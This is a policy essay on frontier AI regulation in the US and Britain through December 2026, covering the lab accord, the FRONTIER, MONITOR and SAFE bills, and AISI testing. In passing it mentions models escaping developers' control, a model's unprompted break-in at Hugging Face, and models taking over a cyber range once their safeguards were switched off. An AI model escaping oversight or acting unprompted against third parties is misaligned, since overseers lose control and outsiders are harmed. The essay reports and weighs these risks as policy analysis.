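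This secrecy also affects useful products. A company that wants to build a hospital tool on the next model cannot tell its customer when the model will arrive, and the model's developer cannot tell the company what officials will look for. Five Democratic senators called the administration's standards opaque in a letter described in the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In the letter itself, the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they ask for a framework in law so that companies and their customers can "understand the rules of the road".

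Officials have a reason to keep some of the framework secret, since a published list of dangerous test questions would help developers train for the test and might help attackers. They could still publish the kinds of risk they consider, how long a review takes and who makes the decision, none of which would help anyone build a weapon.

### The September accord

In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for independent evaluators to work inside their laboratories. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

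The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed dates in early December with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team; appoint an outside auditor; publish a dated plan for technical controls |
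| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls; try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The order of these steps is slightly odd, because each company may hire its auditor a month before it finishes writing its own minimum standards, which the auditor would presumably check. The accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company that misses a deadline breaks no federal law, although California could probably fine it if it had copied the commitment into the framework it publishes under SB 53.

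The commitments could still be useful. An auditor inside a company learns things that officials would otherwise have to guess, and a board committee makes it harder for directors to say they did not know about a risk. How useful the commitments are will depend on the contracts. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier developers, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for each company to take in several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements, whereas the accord's deadlines require only one auditor.

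Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, supports independent monitors but does not want to rely on companies volunteering. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only legislation can extend the requirement to every company. This is a good argument, because the developer most likely to cause trouble is also the least likely to sign a voluntary accord.

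### Who controls the government's testers

The federal government's main testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which had taken that name by November 2026. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and many people still use the old name.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carried the story, describes the centre as an independent division of the department and says the arrangement has raised concerns about its independence.

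An innocent explanation is that the White House runs the accord and the review, so it needs to know what the testers find, and that a president's staff often coordinate work between departments. But a tester's report has value only if its conclusions don't depend on who built the model. If White House staff see results early and informally, they can press for a softer conclusion about a company they favour or a harsher one about a company they dislike. Outsiders could not easily detect this, because the criteria are secret.

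The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the June order, warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The same demand for evidence could apply to the testers. Publishing test methods where it is safe, and recording every contact between the White House and the testing staff, would let others check whether the centre treats companies alike.

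### The drafts that would have overridden state law

The US Constitution lets federal law override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Most federal proposals made between June and September 2026 offered AI companies preemption in exchange for national safety duties.

The first was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in early June. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, it would have required frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits by CAISI-licensed organisations. LawAI adds that the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and moved it out of the standards agency NIST.

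In return, the draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). OpenAI proposed a similar bargain that week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's "reverse federalism" would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop the states from adding to them.

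Members of both parties opposed the draft. The House Democratic Commission on AI announced its opposition within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

Obernolte and Trahan replaced the draft with the shorter FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It still overrode state laws, but only those that put new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

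A third attempt began in the Senate in September. John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who should test the models.

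Supporters of preemption argue that fifty different state laws would cost developers a great deal without making anyone safer. The cost would fall hardest on medium-sized companies with small legal teams. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, supported the July bill because it offered uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

As of 2026, though, only three states had passed laws on frontier models, and those laws share a definition of a critical safety incident. Where they differ, as on the deadline for reporting an incident, a company can usually comply with all of them by following the strictest. Preemption would therefore have saved companies little at first and mainly protected them from future state laws. It would also have prevented states from responding to new dangers for three years, during which developers might replace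 their models several times.

### Three bills that leave state laws alone

The bargain had collapsed by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. None of them would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
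| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, in the July text | Advanced AI models | Frontier models, including those a company uses only internally |
| Who tests or assesses | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | No | Yes | No, but a model must meet federal safety standards |
| How the government can block a model | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary, in the July text | Refusing approval | Order from the Commerce Secretary |
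| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Position in early December 2026 | Introduced in July; Trahan has since revised it | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Discussion draft in the House |

None of the three bills is aimed at ordinary errors such as the missing "not".

#### FRONTIER: outside assessors and emergency orders

The July text puts the heaviest duties on the biggest spenders. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of those below:

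- **Every frontier developer** publishes a report on each new frontier model and reports critical safety incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, also hire an independent verification organisation. This is a private assessor with a federal licence that can see the company's unredacted records at any time.

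A start-up with $3 billion of funding and no revenue would escape the upper tiers, as it does in California. But it would still have to report incidents, and the fine for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

The definition of an incident covers cases that the state laws miss. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the definition's four triggers require no harm. A developer would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours even if nobody had used them. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control.

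The assessor has to judge whether a company's precautions are good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Few other rules explicitly take into account what the public would lose if a model stayed off the market. But simply comparing averages can justify a lot of danger. If a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 5 per cent. Very few people would accept a one-in-twenty chance of such a disaster from a chatbot. The developer also chooses and hires the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as a company paying its own auditor, although Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the assessors remained independent.

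An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so a model could be unavailable for 135 days before the Secretary must make a new finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order there, and the developer can also go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day for each violation, or $1.35 billion for a single violation lasting 135 days.

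Under the July text, federal officials may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. The bill would therefore limit the administration's power as well as add to it, because officials could no longer cite such a risk to justify an order without putting their evidence in writing and defending it. They could presumably still make an informal request like the one OpenAI received, but a company would find it easier to refuse.

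The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the July bill, highlights this emergency power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticises the bill for doing very little to set up the office that would run it. That office would have 180 days to write the rules on safety frameworks and on licensing assessors, and without staff it would probably miss the deadline or copy what the companies already do.

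#### MONITOR: a licence for each model

Schiff's bill is the closest to the licensing proposals of 2023. Advanced models would need approval before release, and independent organisations would test them. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does, which is a fair comparison as far as the need for consent goes. The advantage of a law is that it can set criteria and time limits.

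The drawback of an approval system is that every covered model has to wait, including the harmless ones. If developers released 15 such models a year and each approval took two months, users would lose 30 model-months of access a year. If the government instead had only FRONTIER's emergency power and used it once a year for the full 135 days, they would lose about four and a half. But the government would issue an emergency order only if somebody noticed the danger, whereas an approval system requires somebody to check each model. Which is better depends on how often a dangerous model would go unnoticed without required approval, which is as uncertain as it was for the licences proposed in 2023.

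#### SAFE: government testers, liability and a limit on speed

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Because the government would do the testing, this bill would be the most vulnerable to political pressure on testers. If the White House can pressure CAISI's staff now, it could also do so when their test results determine whether a product can be sold.

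Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this kind of assurance exists yet, so the government has to supply it at first and can hand it over to approved private firms later. If so, MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on an industry that still has to grow. The best arrangement for the next few years is probably government testing by a body that the White House does not supervise, but none of the bills clearly provides such a body.

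SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under this rule, Hugging Face could probably have claimed its losses from OpenAI. This liability is narrower than the kind that worried British ministers in 2023, because developers would pay for what their models did unprompted, not for what customers chose to do with them. Developers would therefore have little reason to make models refuse medical or legal questions. They might still limit what their agents can do on live websites, which would make some useful agents work more slowly or ask for permission more often.

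The bill's most unusual provision would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or the resources used to develop them, and require the company to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. Limits on the speed of development would be hard to define. A model's score on a test can double because the model is better or because the developer trained it for the test, and a limit on computation would miss improvements in method.

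The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the Act became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If the President signed it on 1 July 2027, they would start in January 2029. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. It would be useful if officials used it to write standards and hire testers, since the European Union had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because it had no standards ready. A better plan would introduce the simple duties first, such as incident reporting, which doesn't require a testing standard.

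### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

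Those limits resemble FRONTIER's, but safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. This can happen because a law that specifies when the government may block a model also implies that it may not do so in other cases. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic would revise the draft.

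In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a stricter plan in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

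The proposed wait need not delay useful products. A hospital could use the new model during those 60 to 90 days, and only the developer would have to wait to use it in its own research. But the wait could slow progress considerably. If a developer that produces a much stronger model every six months has to wait two or three months each time, it would produce about four such models over three years instead of six. Patients who might have benefited from the later models would wait longer for them, but the public would have more time to learn what the earlier ones do.

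David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. His criticism has some merit for evaluators and risk assessments, which a leading company can afford more easily than its smaller rivals. It applies less well to the proposed wait, which would bind the developers with the strongest models first and give the others time to catch up.

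The October draft suggests that capture can also take the opposite form. A company that helps write a law may make it too weak to constrain it, and a weak federal law could satisfy Congress for years. Both complaints are reasons to check who drafted each clause and who would be exempt from it, but neither shows that a particular safety duty is wrong. The administration also has its own interest in the outcome, since a law with written criteria would limit its current discretion.

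### China and smaller developers

Opponents of these bills can argue that delaying American models helps China. An American official cannot block a model that a Chinese company publishes, and customers waiting for an American model may adopt a Chinese one.

This argument is stronger against some rules than others. A review before release delays sales, but the developer can continue its research while it waits, so the country's technical lead stays roughly the same. A limit on the growth of capabilities, or a wait before using a model for research, shrinks the lead. If American developers are eight months ahead, a three-month wait that applies only to them could eliminate more than a third of their lead. Supporters of pacing therefore need either a lead they are willing to reduce or an agreement with China.

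Another reply, from the senators who wrote to the administration in August, is that clear standards strengthen national security by preserving incentives to build and use "trusted American models". A foreign bank or hospital may well prefer a supplier whose models an independent body has tested. A secret review will reassure it less, and it may worry that Washington could withdraw a model without giving a reason.

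The danger to smaller developers depends mostly on the details of each bill. A 10^26 threshold exempts nearly all of them, and FRONTIER's tiers spare a growing company the most expensive duties until it is very large. MONITOR could be harder on a newcomer, because a company with only one model earns nothing from it while waiting for approval, whereas Google has other income. Congress could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for decisions and paying for a small company's first assessment.

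Leaving things as they are does not clearly favour small companies either. OpenAI's chief executive can call the White House when a launch is held up. A start-up whose model worries an official probably lacks that access and has no published criteria to cite.

### What happens in January 2027

No AI bill was close to becoming law in early December. House committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

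Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, although the two are still talking. Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The sponsors of SAFE published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, while Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, stresses clear rules and room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

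Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The next Congress will be much friendlier to these bills because Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and Thune will no longer be majority leader, which weakens the group that was negotiating the September draft. A federal override of state law therefore looks less likely, although the companies will probably keep asking for one.

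Any bill still needs President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of the votes in each house to override his veto. That makes Republican support valuable, and only SAFE, the strictest of the three bills, has Republican support. The President might accept a bill that resembles what his administration already does. But the administration is used to deciding in private, so it has most reason to resist the bills' written criteria, hearings and time limits, which would protect developers and their customers from arbitrary decisions.

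## Britain since 2024: voluntary testing and the call for a regulator

Both of Britain's main parties have accepted in government that developers of the most capable models will eventually need binding duties, but by early December 2026 neither had introduced a bill to create them. Developers still choose whether to let British officials test a model before release, and two parliamentary committees want a regulator with legal powers.

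### The case for duties, without a date

In February 2024 the Conservative government replied to the consultation on its white paper. It kept the five principles and left existing regulators in charge of how businesses use AI. But it now made a "pro-innovation case" for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop the most capable foundation models. According to Computer Weekly, it expected voluntary measures to be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems.

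Ministers argued, as they had in 2023, that acting before anyone understood the risks would deprive Britain of some of AI's benefits. They promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", but again did not say what evidence would make them act.

In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to say what would trigger legislation, such as a model's test results or the computation used to train it. It also asked for quarterly reports to Parliament on developments relevant to those criteria, which would have let Parliament check whether it was time to act. The July election left the request to the next government.

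A House of Lords committee report on LLMs, also from February 2024, accused ministers of taking too narrow a view of AI safety and neglecting both opportunities and near-term harms. The peers warned that, unless this changed, Britain might come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

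The House of Lords (2024) also examined testing for the riskiest models and the market for audits. techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released* explains that its immediate priority was "accredited standards and common auditing methods", partly because they would help businesses to adopt AI. The peers also wanted some regulators to have powers to investigate and punish, and they wanted a legal review of liability. Standards were a sensible priority, but even in 2025 the government thought it too early to certify auditing methods.

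The peers' other main worry was regulatory capture. They wanted ministers to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy and to tighten governance in the technology department and its new testing institute, according to Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI House of Lords report*. A dispute in September 2026 revived the concern. The chair of ARIA, a public research funder, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the ARIA post. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

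### Which central functions were built

The 2023 white paper promised seven central functions. By February 2024 the government had recruited a team to assess risks across sectors, published guidance for regulators and asked several of them to explain their approach to AI by the end of April. It gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise. Four regulators, including those for data protection and financial conduct, launched a pilot advice service for innovators. The risk register and the system for evaluating the framework had fallen behind, and ministers were still planning to consult on both.

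These services were useful, but they did not put any institution in charge. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published that September, that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI". Coordination was the least demanding task the white paper had given to central government, but the one the sector approach most depended on.

The committee agreed with the white paper that responsibility for a faulty model should rest with whoever can best prevent the harm, but it thought large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Leaving liability to contracts was likely to lead to this.

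### Labour's promised law

Labour won the 2024 election and said it would legislate for the most powerful models. In *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, recommended a narrow first bill. The bill would have built regulatory capacity and the scientific knowledge of public safety risks that the government lacked, with an independent, technical testing institute.

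The Guardian reported in September 2026 that a plan to make testing compulsory had lapsed that year. On 22 September, Heaton (2026) noted in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that a two-year-old promise of legislation had still not produced a bill. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

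### Testing by invitation

Britain's main source of knowledge about frontier models is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It employs more than a hundred technical experts. At a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, leading developers agreed to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. AISI's access still depends on voluntary cooperation. It cannot order a company to hand over a model or to delay a release if tests raise concerns.

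Despite the agreement, the Commons science committee found in May 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access. Publicity is almost the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and nobody can impose it while the names are secret. The MPs also feared that access would remain a problem without powers to compel it, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

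In 2026 the Trump administration was the obstacle to testing, because it had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before release. It had withdrawn the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day British ministers announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

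AISI's work is valuable when it does get a model. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely stage attacks. AISI had hardened this one and had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. No model had beaten even AISI's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

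The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The test shows what the models can do if someone gets around their safeguards, which officials need to know before deciding how strong those safeguards must be. Under these conditions, it cannot show how often a customer could use the public versions to break into a company with an alert security team.

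AISI said its findings supported OpenAI's rating of both models' hacking ability as "Critical". Because the two agreed, the case doesn't show what would happen if AISI judged a model dangerous and its developer disagreed, but under the present arrangement the developer could still release the model.

### Ten gaps

That possibility is one of the main concerns in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs. The committee had taken evidence in October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, and then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and AISI. It praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models nor disclosure of incidents.

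The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Other governments have at least partly filled most of them.

| Gap in Britain | A rule elsewhere that addresses it |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | The EU's Code of Practice makes each developer set limits in advance |
| No legal power to obtain a model | The EU's AI Office can demand access, including to the weights |
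| No independent check of safety claims | The EU's Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Too little control over training, containment and internal use | California requires large developers to plan for risks from internal use |
| No duty to prove safety before release | The EU's Code asks for a report justifying the release |
| No compulsory incident reporting | California allows 15 days for a report and New York 72 hours |
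| No power to restrict or stop a model | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall one |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | The EU's safety duties still apply to the most capable open-weight models |
| Weak liability and redress | The EU's product liability law covers defective software |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who handle the most serious risks |

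Some gaps would take fewer resources to close than others. Parliament could require incident reports and protect whistleblowers without new testing capacity. A power to demand models would build on work AISI already does. The first gap is the hardest to close, because a regulator cannot sensibly stop a model until someone has decided how much danger is too much. *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), reports continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are. The committee wants the government to make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them.

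### Five approaches and a regulator

The committee doubted that any single kind of law would be enough, and set out five that might have to work together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights are breached
- criminal penalties for using models to do harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

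The duty to prevent harm could matter most for the hospital whose LLM drops "not" from discharge letters. A developer that knew its model made such errors and did nothing might be in breach, even if no regulator had written a rule about summaries. Digital rights might help an injured patient get redress. Criminal penalties would be irrelevant because nobody misused the model, but they would matter if a gang used it to attack the hospital's computers.

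A general duty can cover dangers that its drafters did not foresee, but companies may not know how to comply with it. The duty of reasonable care in California's vetoed SB 1047 had the same problem. A duty that covered every harm customers caused would also revive ministers' 2023 concern about excessive liability. Parliament could reduce both problems by limiting the duty to harms that a developer could reasonably foresee and prevent.

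The committee proposed a regulator to enforce these rules. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already asked for one with "the teeth to ensure enforcement", in the words of its chair, Alex Sobel (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

Making AISI the regulator would draw on its experts, but developers may tell a tester less if it can also fine them. British aviation deals with this problem by having one body investigate accidents without assigning blame and another regulate the airlines. Similarly, AISI could test foundation models while a separate regulator decides what to do about the results. AISI would still need a legal right to examine models, just as accident investigators have a right to examine wreckage.

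### Does trust speed adoption?

In *Guardrails for growth*, the committee argues that safety rules would help economic growth. It reasons that Britain will benefit from AI only if people use it widely, that people will not do so if they distrust it, and that recent incidents have damaged their trust.

The committee cites estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year. It equates this to as much as £38 billion of additional output a year, based on the top of the range. The bottom gives about £12 billion. More importantly, the estimates cover the value of AI, not how regulation affects the speed of adoption.

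Whether a rule speeds adoption depends on why people hold back. A hospital may refuse a tool because it cannot tell whether the underlying model is reliable. If the law made the developer publish the model's error rates, the hospital might buy the tool. Published error rates would not persuade a firm that finds the same tool too expensive, and the firm would be even less likely to buy it if the developer passed on the cost of the new rule. The committee's claim is plausible for hospitals, banks and public services, which have a lot to lose from a bad purchase, but much less so for the many people who already use chatbots without asking who tested them.

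Ministers accept that AI adoption depends on trust. Narayan told the UK Parliament that Britain would capture AI's opportunities only if people "adopt it with trust". The dispute is about whether AISI can earn that trust through expertise alone.

### The October measures

The government had announced its own plan five weeks before the committee reported. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it would expand two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems. It would prepare for AI-agent emergencies, which could spread faster than those governments are used to. It would also consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI that escapes human control.

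The most promising idea was to find ways to identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents. California's law mostly leaves out near misses, which include failures that do no damage but reveal a weakness. The government planned to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to implement them. If the duty to report falls mainly on operators, it will miss many important failures. A power company can report that an agent behaved strangely on its network, but it cannot know that the same model escaped from its developer's test environment the week before.

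In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and compared AISI with the factory inspectorate of 1833. Narayan said that earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so Parliament created four inspectors. The history supports the minister's point that a law needs capable people to enforce it, but the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, whereas AISI has to be invited.

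Later in October the government proposed something closer to that right. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Officials would use this power when they saw a reason to, instead of requiring developers to submit every model, so most releases could go ahead without government testing. But developers would have to guess when officials might step in, and broad discretion without published criteria has already caused them trouble in Washington.

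### Reynolds's argument from access

By the end of November the government sounded more alarmed. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs part of a letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be accelerating development. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Days later the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm.

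On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, nevertheless rejected a new law. He told the BBC it would be a problem if Britain took a legal step "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". He also thought compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms on which companies sell AI in Britain.

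One of Reynolds's two arguments was that a British law would achieve little. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. The government had used similar reasoning in September to reject an emergency "kill switch". Blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

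This is right about a criminal who attacks British companies from abroad with an open-weight model, but wrong about a faulty model inside a British hospital, because the hospital becomes safer as soon as it stops using the model.

The argument about access is more serious, because losing the best models would hurt everyone in Britain who uses them. It covers both British customers' need to be able to buy models and AISI's need to see them early. According to the Guardian, officials fear that a new regulator might also cause AISI to lose its early access to American models.

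### From ignorance to access

In 2023 ministers said they did not know enough to write good rules. That argument has weakened as knowledge has improved. AISI can now test whether a model can take over a company's network, which nobody could have done with much confidence in 2023.

The argument from access does not weaken in the same way, because losing access to models does more harm as they become more useful. A minister could therefore use it against every future law. It is also especially strong for a medium-sized country, whereas ignorance was a problem for every government. But it can be tested: if binding duties drive developers away, some should have left the places that already have them.

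A developer's likely response to compulsory testing depends on how much it would lose by leaving Britain. Suppose a new model would earn £300 million in Britain over a useful life of 12 months. A compulsory test costs £3 million and delays the British launch by one month. The developer would still earn £275 million, or £272 million after paying for the test, so it would have no commercial reason to leave. The same test would make Britain unprofitable for a small developer that would earn £2 million there, but an exemption for small firms would solve that problem. The law could also remove the delay by requiring developers to submit their models but letting them launch before the results are ready.

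A developer might also leave Britain to deter larger countries from copying its law. That would have been a better reason in 2023, because by 2026 the European Union and California had already set the precedent.

### What developers have done elsewhere

The European Union provides the best evidence of how developers respond to regulation, because its duties are stricter than anything Britain has proposed in detail. Developers have launched some products late there, but most leading American companies signed the Code of Practice. The law did not end early cooperation with testers either. Within six weeks of the Commission gaining its enforcement powers, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

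Developers have also stayed in California since SB 53 took effect, although their headquarters are there and leaving would be difficult. ChatGPT is unavailable in mainland China, but China controls political content and is a rival of the United States, so its example is a poor guide to the effects of a British duty to report incidents.

The evidence from these places counts against the claim that binding duties generally drive developers away, but none of them is a medium-sized country acting alone. The European Union has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a developer risks less by refusing a British demand. The evidence therefore does not show how developers would respond to an expensive test that only Britain required.

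Britain could avoid much of that risk by asking developers for copies of the safety reports they already write for the European Commission and the incident reports they already write for several American states. Sending copies would cost almost nothing, and a company would be very unlikely to give up British customers to avoid it.

The greater threat to access probably comes from Washington. In July 2026 a parliamentary committee warned that a foreign power could cut British researchers off from AI "at a whim", pointing to recent American restrictions, as Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) reports. The American request to keep new models from AISI also came when Britain had no AI law, so avoiding regulation had not protected British access.

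Reynolds could answer that a law would give President Trump a reason to go further, as his anger at European fines suggests. That is a good reason to avoid rules that seem aimed at American companies, but a weaker objection to duties copied from California, which already apply to those companies.

An international agreement would remove the problem, because developers could not escape their duties by moving to another country. Burnham has put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and Byrne's committee is taking evidence on a convention to be agreed that year. It would need the support of the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, but the American administration opposes binding rules even at home.

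## What the evidence says about costs and benefits

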